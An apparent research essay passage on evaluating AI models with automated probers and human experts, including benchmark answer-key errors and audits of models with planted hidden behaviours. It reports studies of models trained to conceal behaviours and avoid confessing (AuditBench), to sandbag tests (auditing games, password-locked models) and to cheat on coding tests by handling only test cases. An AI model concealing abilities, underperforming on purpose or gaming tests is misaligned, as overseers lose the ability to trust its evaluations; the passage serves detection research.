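Huang and colleagues compared ProbeLLM with existing benchmarks by pooling equal numbers of failures from the two sources, clustering them, and looking for clusters with failures from only one source. Evaluators could compare two probers in the same way.

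The evaluators then start with the prober that makes the most valid finds per dollar, and add members one at a time. Suppose another $100 of this prober's tests would add 19 finds. Candidate A would add 30 finds for $100, and candidate B would add 9 for $20. B joins first, because its rate is 45 finds per $100. The evaluators then recount what A would add to the enlarged team. If 6 of A's 30 finds are among the 9 that B added, A would now add 24, which is still more than 19, so it joins too. A third candidate that would add 12 finds for $100 is left out, because spending that money on the first prober would add more.

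B's high rate may not last, since a cheap prober with a small reach can run out of new finds quickly, as Gemma did. The volume control also changes as the team grows, because each candidate is compared with running more tests from whichever current member is still finding the most. The evaluators stop adding members when no candidate does better than those extra tests.

Evaluators should compare each candidate's finds with the current team's, not with those of all the other candidates. If only two candidates make a particular find, comparing all the candidates with each other would credit neither, and leaving both out would lose the find. Picking the candidate with the largest gain also favours candidates that got lucky in the trial, so evaluators should repeat the comparison with new runs before settling on a team.

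## Adding human experts

Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so a team of them can still share blind spots. Human experts have also learned from patients, laboratory equipment and failed projects, and may suggest tests that no model would propose. But their time is expensive, so evaluators have to choose which tasks to give them.

### What an expert can do

An expert can suggest abilities to test that the prober would not think of. This may take only a few minutes. An electrician, for example, could describe a fault that apprentices usually misdiagnose and leave the prober to write the tests.

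An expert can also correct the prober's drafts. This catches tasks that have no solution, like GPT-4o's impossible solid, but takes longer because the expert has to work through each draft, as the reviewers of MATH² did.

If the prober writes a sound question that it can't answer, an expert can supply the answer key. This is often the job that takes the most expert time, because the expert has to solve the problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem in FrontierMath, a set written by professional mathematicians, takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

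Finally, an expert can recognise a correct answer that the judge has marked as a failure. A mathematician may be able to check a counterexample in minutes, but a long proof could take days. Reviewers cannot settle some answers at all, and in Nie and colleagues' study of unsolved questions they left more than a third of the approved answers undecided.

### Whether experts and models make different mistakes

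A mixed group can do better than its members only if they miss different things. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed their top five diagnoses.

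A program converted the answers into codes from a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for a disease counted as the same answer. Each diagnosis earned 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The program multiplied these points by a weight based on the accuracy of the list's source. The diagnosis with the most points came first on the group's list.

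Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five combined outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding one physician still improved the results of every model and of the five combined. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases.

The most accurate model missed 34% of diagnoses, and the physicians missed 49% on average. If their misses were independent, the model and a physician would both miss the same diagnosis in about 17% of cases. The actual figure was about 24%, a correlation of about 0.3. The models' answers were more similar to one another than to the physicians', particularly when both answers were wrong. Adding another model no more accurate than the physician would therefore probably have helped less than adding the physician.

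Across all the cases, people proposed 9,218 distinct medical concepts and the models proposed 14,251. Together they proposed 18,130 distinct concepts, so 5,339 came from both groups and 3,879 came only from people. The models therefore never proposed 42% of the concepts that people did, even though the models' total includes answers to every prompt the researchers tried. Many of these ideas were wrong.

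Diagnosis resembles open-ended testing in some ways. The vocabulary contains more than 83,000 disorders, and the researchers had to decide when two differently worded answers meant the same thing, as evaluators do when they count the abilities they have found. However, the physicians answered questions rather than inventing them, and each case had a known diagnosis that other doctors had checked. The scoring also favors agreement, so it would give little weight to an ability that only one tester noticed.

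The platform's editors may have left out very rare and very common conditions, so Zöller and colleagues regard the improvements they found as an upper limit for clinical practice. Newer models presumably miss fewer diagnoses, which leaves less for a physician to add.

The overlap between the problems that human and automated testers find in the same AI model is harder to establish. Developers use both kinds of tester, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that many red-teaming campaigns take place in private and end in brief summaries with little detail on method. Even if a summary gave the number of problems each group found, we would need the lists to know how many both had found.

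### Advice or separate answers

The benefit of a mixed group also depends on how its members work together. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements using more than 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer and faked videos. In the first, a person saw the AI's answer before making a final choice. In the second, the person and the AI answered separately, and another person settled any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. The second arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall, but it required the additional person in 22% to 49% of cases and did not always beat the AI alone.

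When the AI was correct, people who disagreed with it accepted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person independently sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer rejected it in 80% of disagreements, compared with only 47% for the second person.

Separate answers were more accurate than advice overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. They were 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, separate answers would be less accurate than advice whenever the AI was right less than about 53% of the time. This could easily happen when a model judges a stronger subject's apparent successes, since most of the approved answers that people checked in Nie and colleagues' study were wrong.

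### Tests written by experts

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 academic questions for which experts supplied both the ideas and the answers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI gathered them from nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions. According to Epoch AI, the contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes. That averages $200 per question, and $200 would have paid for nearly 600 of the tasks that passed Lu and colleagues' novelty filter.

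Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that the organisers removed any question an AI model answered correctly during testing. Scale AI describes another check, in which models with web search identified questions that might be easy to look up. People then audited these questions, removed the ones they could easily find online, and replaced some with others from a reserve.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score on the text-only questions, 55.5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. Artificial Analysis has since moved the full exam to its list of legacy evaluations, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists a 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond, instead. A score of 55.5% may be closer to the maximum than it looks, because many of the original exam's official answers are wrong.

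In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions using subject experts and repeated attempts by leading models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some corrections affected only the unscored explanation that comes with the answer. On the questions whose wording or answer key changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Its accuracy on the full text-only set rose from 33% to 43%, which implies that such questions made up about a quarter of that set. Experts made the final decisions, but the new keys may slightly favour models because the models' answers were part of the evidence.

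FrontierMath had similar flaws. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of them.

Removing the questions that models get right raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts write 10,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the sound ones but never match a wrong key. The filter leaves 1,900 sound questions and 500 with wrong keys, so the share rises from 5% to 21%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found this pattern in a set of questions about images. It counted an answer as disputed if no more than three of ten annotators had given it. Disputed answers made up 13% of the whole set but 53% of the questions that every model failed.

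Disagreement between the models and the key can help reviewers find these errors. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study of 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. The key was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), the models all gave the same answer, different from the key's, to 134 of 1,500 questions about images. A person could check those 134 much faster than the whole set.

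However, this method would not flag questions that only the newest model answers correctly, and an ability beyond the prober is most likely to appear on those questions. The model's confidence may help identify them. When Zhai and colleagues revised a set of questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error on them, a measure of the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. The model had often been confident in answers that the original key marked wrong.

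### Unwritten knowledge and its limits

Experts know some things that aren't written down, so a prober can't learn them from documents. A technician may recognise a failing pump by its sound, or know which step of a published method never works as described.

One corrected question from Humanity's Last Exam shows how this knowledge can be both useful and hard to score. It concerned speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having another model draft words for it to accept or reject. The question asked how often the drafts would be accepted if both models were the same. The probability of accepting a word is

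min(1, P_target/P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to that word. For identical models, the result is exactly 1. The original key said less than 1, because drafting and checking use different calculations on the chip, and small numerical differences between them can lead to a rejection. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to 1. An engineer who has run such a system could reasonably defend the original answer, so the question should have specified whether it was about the theory or real hardware.

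Useful ideas don't always require special training. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, chosen partly by whether a failure would surprise people. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. Google DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that leading models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Because the prizes reward failures, the competition is unlikely to reveal unexpected abilities.

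Any narrow field has few experts, and their abilities change more slowly than those of the models they test. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. Corrections to the problems can explain only part of that rise. A mathematician who wrote problems that the older model couldn't solve may struggle to write any that the newer one can't, or even to follow its proofs. A proof checker such as Lean would help with checking the proofs but not with writing harder problems.

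Experts who work with AI may also begin to repeat its ideas. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that physicians occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for an incorrect one that the AI suggested. But AI can make people's mistakes more varied. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, a measure of shared errors was 25.7 among participants who used AI during the task, compared with 47.1 among unaided participants. The unaided participants' errors were not independent, as their majority votes were right 70.5% of the time, compared with the 75.6% expected from independent errors.

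In both studies, people diagnosed cases they were given. An expert who has to decide what to test has no given case to start from, so a list of the model's suggestions might influence them much more.

### Using expert time well

The experts should therefore write down their ideas separately before seeing any of the model's. For each idea, they describe the situation, what a skilled person would do, and how likely they think the subject is to succeed. They can add ideas after reading the model's list, but the evaluators should record these separately to see whether they are closer to the model's ideas than the earlier ones.

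The prober then turns each idea into several tests and adds automatic checks where it can. The expert looks at one or two of the tests to make sure they still require the intended knowledge, which GPT-4o's drafts for AgentCoMa did not.

After the subject has taken the tests, the experts review only results that are exclusive, surprising or disputed:

- An exclusive find is one that only a single prober or expert led to.
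- A surprising result is one that the experts' forecasts made unlikely, such as a pass to which most of them gave less than a 10% chance. Forecasts made in advance set a stricter standard than asking people afterwards what surprised them, as Lu and colleagues did.
- A disputed result is one where the judges disagree with each other, or where the subject confidently contradicts the answer key.

The experts should also check a random sample of the remaining results, since agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time, depending on the test set. If 10% of the undisputed results are wrong, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include at least one wrong result.

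Each reviewer should reach a verdict before seeing the judge's, and a second expert should settle disagreements. Suppose 120 of 1,000 results need review, and the evaluators add 50 at random. If the second expert is needed as often as in Berger and colleagues' data, the experts will make 207 to 253 judgements in total. At 15 minutes each, that takes 52 to 63 hours, compared with 250 hours for one expert to review everything. For disputed successes on very hard tasks, where the judge is often wrong, it may be better to have two experts examine every case.

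### Measuring what the experts add

Vaccaro and colleagues want to measure how much AI increases people's ability to cause harm. They recommend testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, and they define a synergy ratio,

S = HAI / max(H, AI),

where HAI is the result for the combination, H is the result for people alone, and AI is the result for the AI alone. Evaluators can use the same design with valid finds as the result. If experts alone make 25 finds, the prober alone makes 60 and the two together make 75, the ratio is 1.25.

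That ratio is misleading if the combined team had more money than the prober alone. Forty hours of expert time at $150 an hour costs $6,000, which would buy about 17,600 more tasks at the $0.34 that Lu and colleagues paid for each task their filter kept. If the prober alone makes 70 finds with the extra $6,000, the experts add 5 finds instead of 15, and the ratio is 1.07.

Evaluators should measure the value of the experts' ideas separately from that of their reviews. They can measure the ideas by comparing runs with and without the experts' ideas and having the same reviewers check both. The reviewers should not have written any of the ideas or know which tests came from experts. As with any other addition, the unaided prober should also take the experts' tests.

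The number of finds is a poor measure of how well experts review, because an expert who correctly rejects ten false finds lowers the total. A better measure is the number of verdicts the reviewers changed, with a separate panel checking a sample of those changes.

With only four or five experts, one inventive person may account for most of the gain. The evaluators can check this by leaving out each expert's ideas in turn and recalculating the gain. If most of it disappears without one person, they would need to repeat the experiment with other experts before predicting what a new group would add.

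## Testing the augmented prober on models with planted behaviours

Experts and extra model families can help find more abilities, but in an ordinary model nobody knows how many abilities every tester missed. Researchers therefore train a particular behaviour into a model, hide it, and test whether a prober that hasn't been told what it is can find it. These *planted behaviours* let researchers count misses as easily as finds.

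### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 subjects for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one subject favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

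The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the subjects learned from 6,000 sample conversations, of which 3,000 were meant to bring out the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a model with the subject's name had shown the behaviour.

Many subjects then admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected confessions and had another model rewrite them to remove the admission. They trained half of the subjects on the rewritten replies alone. The rest also received the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 subjects.

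The prober was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025. It questioned a subject until it had written 25,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a single word), and then submitted ten guesses. A judge that knew the answer counted the run as a success if any of the ten was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each subject and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

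The test is lenient because the prober gets ten guesses. A prober that submitted the same ten common faults every time, without asking the subject anything, would succeed on every subject whose behaviour was on its list. Every subject also has a planted behaviour, so there is no penalty for false accusations. The differences in success rate between tools are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

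### What the tools added

Haiku could chat with the subject in every run, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. Some tools sampled text from the subject in ways ordinary conversation doesn't allow, and others read or altered the numbers the subject computes internally. Another tool gave Haiku transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program.

| What Haiku had besides chat | Successful runs |
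|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three simple sampling tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three tools, with a second model writing varied inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the subject's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The simple sampling tools made no measurable difference, since the standard error of each rate is at least 1.6 points. But they were the best tools in the study when a second model wrote the inputs.

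However, this comparison does not control for the number of inputs. Each call to an improved tool sent the subject either 20 or 100 inputs, and Haiku's limit of 25,000 tokens covered only what Haiku itself wrote. It could therefore run 100 tests with one short request. None of the 13 set-ups let Haiku send 100 ordinary questions at once, so the gain of 16 to 22.5 points could come from the unusual sampling, the variety of the inputs or simply their number.

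The gain also came mostly from subjects that had learned from documents. The best tool, which has the subject continue raw text, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained that way. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the subjects that had learned from conversations. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had also been trained with confessions as examples to avoid. On this group, 9 of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

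Tools that use the subject's internal activity showed a similar pattern. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the groups that had received confessions as examples to avoid. A developer who tested these tools only on the easiest group would have missed that drop.

One subject was sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. With chat alone, Haiku identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. One internal tool showed activity related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led Haiku to ask about AI policy. With that tool, Haiku succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, and with other tools it succeeded in 14 or 15. But if chat alone succeeds in 1 of 16 runs, about 11 runs would give an even chance of finding the behaviour at least once, so the tools mainly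 made the discovery faster. The researchers had used this subject to tune their tools, so the improvement might be smaller on a new one.

The other case is the subject that praised Anthropic's researchers. Haiku rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. One of the improved sampling tools produced text from imagined users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted Haiku to compare how the subject treated people from different companies, and it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the subject and 14 of 16 on another. Haiku could easily have made this comparison without the tool, but it seldom did so.

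### What the Petri average hides

In Petri, one model holds long conversations with another and a judge rates the results. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 standard scenarios on every subject and gave Haiku the 50 most worrying or strange transcripts. The overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, so anyone choosing tools by average success rate would have rejected Petri.

The average does not show how much the transcripts changed which behaviours Haiku found. Haiku identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 by chat alone. Its success fell from 60 runs to 37 on another behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, which led the subject to withhold information that might help users harm animals.

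Suppose an evaluator can afford two runs on each subject and counts a behaviour as found if either run finds it. If the runs are independent and these rates apply to every version of the subject, the chances of success are:

| Two runs | Deference | Animal welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with chat alone | 46% | over 99% | 73% |
| Both with Petri transcripts | 87% | 82% | 85% |
| One of each | 74% | 97% | 85% |

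One chat run and one Petri run together find far more than two chat runs, and this comparison holds the number of runs fixed. The mix only equals two Petri runs on these two behaviours, but Petri did worse than chat over all 14, so an evaluator who doesn't know what is hidden has good reason to use both. The benefit may be smaller for other behaviours, since Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two to illustrate the contrast. It may be larger if repeated chat runs keep succeeding and failing on the same subjects.

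Combining both methods in a single run doesn't work as well. Haiku could still chat when it had the transcripts, but it lost 23 of its 60 successes on animal welfare. Separate runs keep one source of evidence from crowding out the other, but they produce 20 guesses, most of them wrong. In a real investigation no judge knows the answer, so someone would have to test the guesses, as with the investigations that Anthropic's "super-agent" combined.

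### When evidence doesn't lead to a find

Several tools produced good evidence that didn't help Haiku succeed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. To judge the evidence on its own, they gave individual tool outputs to a model that knew the hidden behaviour and asked whether each one would point an investigator towards that behaviour. Part of the gap may come from this method, because a clue is much easier to notice when you know the answer. The researchers offer three explanations for the rest.

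One problem is that the prober doesn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-continuation tool, Haiku never called it. In subjects trained on documents, Haiku succeeded with the simple version in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the improved version reliably brought out. This is probably the easiest problem to fix, since a program can run the tool automatically and generate varied inputs.

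Another is distraction. Haiku questioned the subject about a third as often in runs where it read the Petri summaries. In half of those runs, it used its questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the subject wanted to preserve itself, which almost never came up in chat-only runs. The honesty tool instead made subjects confess to faults they did not have. On the easiest group, success was 5 points lower with Petri than with chat alone, and 11 points lower with the honesty tool.

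Finally, the prober may draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. One subject cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. An internal tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another subject became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but Haiku took it for flattery.

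A stronger prober might make fewer such mistakes. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), more capable models tended to be better at identifying planted flaws. But the sample had only nine models, some of them related, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that forming hypotheses is often the easy part. They took four published cases in which an internal tool had suggested why a model behaved oddly, and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In each case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But these models were told which behaviour to explain, whereas Haiku, like a prober looking for unknown abilities, first had to work out what was unusual about its subject.

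### Human auditing games

People have also tried to find planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that Marks and colleagues (March 2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden aim of pleasing the systems that score answers during training, and three teams discovered it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that internal tools and a search of the training data were key to success when Anthropic later set AI agents the same problem. An outside evaluator would rarely have the training data.

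The UK AI Security Institute, with FAR.AI and Anthropic, later ran a game about hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one group trained five models, two of which deliberately did worse than they could on some tests. The other three did not, but two of them had distracting habits such as switching languages. A second group of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming on purpose.

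The team classified one of the five models correctly. They accused all three honest models and missed one of the two that were hiding abilities. The model they missed was the only one they considered fit to deploy. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Training on a single correct example brought out the full ability of both hiding models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team did not have time to try it on every task.

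AuditBench gives every subject a hidden behaviour, so it can't measure how often a prober wrongly accuses a model without one, as happened in the game. A prober that reports an unexpected ability in every model it tests isn't much use. But the game involved only one team and a handful of models, which the first group had designed to fool the second. The testers also knew which tests might be affected, so they didn't have to imagine an ability or invent a task for it.

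### Abilities behind a password

The models in that game hid their abilities using a method that Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. The subject learns to do a task well when a password is present and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Researchers with the password can measure the subject's true ability, then see how much of it other people can recover without the password.

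Most of the subjects had about 7 billion parameters, and the good examples for programming and mathematics came from GPT-4, a far stronger model. Training on a few good examples usually recovered most of the hidden performance. A single example was often enough for tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples.

Examples from a weaker model did not work as well. The subject outperformed the model that wrote them, but often stayed far below its true ability, however many examples it received. A weak prober that relies on demonstrations may therefore uncover only part of an ability. An automatic checker can help, because it lets the prober reward correct answers without having to produce any. Greenblatt and colleagues recovered most of the hidden performance on some tasks with rewards alone, but only when the subject's visible attempts occasionally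 succeeded.

A password is a simple rule, and an ability that a model hides for some other reason may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards. An overlooked ability also differs from a hidden one because the subject may show it to anyone who sets the right task, but the prober has to think of that task.

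### How the planting affects the result

How researchers plant a behaviour can matter as much as which tool they are testing. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They used seven training methods to make 61 versions, and adjusted the training so that versions with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Tools that read internal activity still succeeded much more often on some versions than on others, and the training method that made one behaviour easiest to find did not always do so for another.

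The researchers then trained 96 more models to imitate the first set. One tool identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the original models but 16.3% in the imitators. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also reports that the results of realism checks on such models correlate with how easily investigators can audit them.

Behaviours that nobody planted may be even harder for these tools. Karvonen and colleagues used an automated investigator to collect odd behaviours from ordinary models. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled it.

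Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than the subjects, then had to predict whether particular changes to a prompt would change the subject's behaviour. Three tools that read the subject's internal activity did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript, and two other companies' models did no better with them. The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour often shows up internally as a topic absent from the conversation. In the Gemma example, the cause was already in the prompt, and seeing "max" and "min" again in the tool's output doesn't show that they caused the error.

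This makes it hard to predict how well the tools would work on an unfamiliar model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also say it is unclear whether current methods for studying models' internals can deal with important failures that behavioural tests miss.

AuditBench has two further limits as a guide to discovering abilities. First, its 14 behaviours are tendencies rather than abilities. Llama could already flatter people before anyone trained it to, so a prober can detect flattery without having to recognise anything it couldn't do itself. Second, the prober, Haiku 4.5, is newer than the subject, Llama 3.3, and generally more capable. The results therefore show how a fairly strong prober looks for unwanted tendencies in a weaker subject, whereas an evaluator of a new frontier model may have a weaker prober and be looking for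 unknown strengths.

### A test with a weak prober and known abilities

A better test would use a prober clearly weaker than its subject, and a list of abilities that only the subject has. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) show how to sort tasks for such a list. They asked Qwen-3-8B and the much stronger Qwen-3.6-35B to find security flaws in short pieces of code. A flaw counted as easy if both models found it in all four attempts. It counted as hard if the stronger model found it in at least four of six attempts and the weaker one in at most one of six. They kept 250 easy flaws and 250 hard ones.

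Tasks that are attempted only a few times can get on the list by luck. On the held-out part of the set, the stronger model found about 71% of the hard flaws, fewer than during selection, and the weaker one found about 8%. Evaluators should therefore confirm each ability on 20 new tasks and keep it only if the subject passes at least 18 and the unaided prober passes at most 2. A subject that is right 70% of the time would pass 18 or more about 3.5% of the time, and a prober that is right 30% of the time would pass 2 or fewer equally often.

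Many of the abilities could occur naturally. A 2024 model could probe a 2026 model as the subject, since researchers already know many things that only the newer one can do. Evaluators could plant other abilities by training copies of the subject in harmless invented skills, such as writing programs in a language made up for the test. They should use several training methods, given how much the method affected Szablewski and colleagues' results. They should also include copies with nothing planted, to catch false discoveries.

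Finke and colleagues' criteria for a good test model can be adapted to check the copies. Their model must withhold only what the weaker model would miss, resist attempts to extract it, and keep the knowledge it withholds. Here, a copy should behave normally outside the planted skill, not reveal the skill when asked what is unusual about itself, and still pass the skill's tests after all its training. Most copies should use the skill whenever a task suits it, so that a miss is due to the prober rather than to deliberate hiding.

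The list should include abilities that test each of a weak prober's four limits: thinking of a task, building it, answering it and recognising a correct answer. The results would show which additions help with which limit. For instance, documents might help with a programming library the prober doesn't know, but not stop a judge from rejecting valid proofs.

The evaluators then run the unaided prober, the volume control, the prober with each addition separately, and the prober with all the additions. Every version except the unaided one gets the same total budget. The people who choose the documents or suggest ideas must not know what is on the list. Otherwise they might give the prober only the manual for the invented language, when it should be one document in a large collection.

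To get credit, the prober must submit a working task and a way to score it, because a vague description such as "unusual programming skill" could match many abilities. The subject must pass the task repeatedly, and the unaided prober must fail it repeatedly. A judge who doesn't know which version of the prober wrote the task then compares it with the list. Valid finds that are not on the list count separately, because a strong subject will also have abilities the evaluators didn't know about.

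The list needs to be fairly long. Suppose it has 40 abilities. The augmented prober finds 8 that the volume control misses, and the control finds 2 that the augmented prober misses. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. With 80 abilities and a split of 16 to 4, that falls to about 1%. Repeating the runs makes the result for each ability more reliable, but it doesn't replace a longer list, because an addition may happen to suit a few particular abilities.

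The evaluators should also repeat the test with probers of different strengths. Gautam and colleagues varied the sizes of both prober and subject in their safety tests, and found that beyond a certain size, stronger probers made the safe models' scores almost indistinguishable. Their tests measured failures, but the same design could show whether an addition to the prober becomes more or less useful as the gap between subject and prober grows. That matters because the gap may be wider for the next model than for any subject in the test.

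The list can still include only abilities that someone has thought of. A prober that finds 60 of 80 listed abilities might find a much smaller share of the ones nobody has thought of, particularly if the people who wrote the list and those who built the prober have similar ideas about what a model might be able to do. Having experts from unrelated fields write part of the list would reduce this problem but not remove it.
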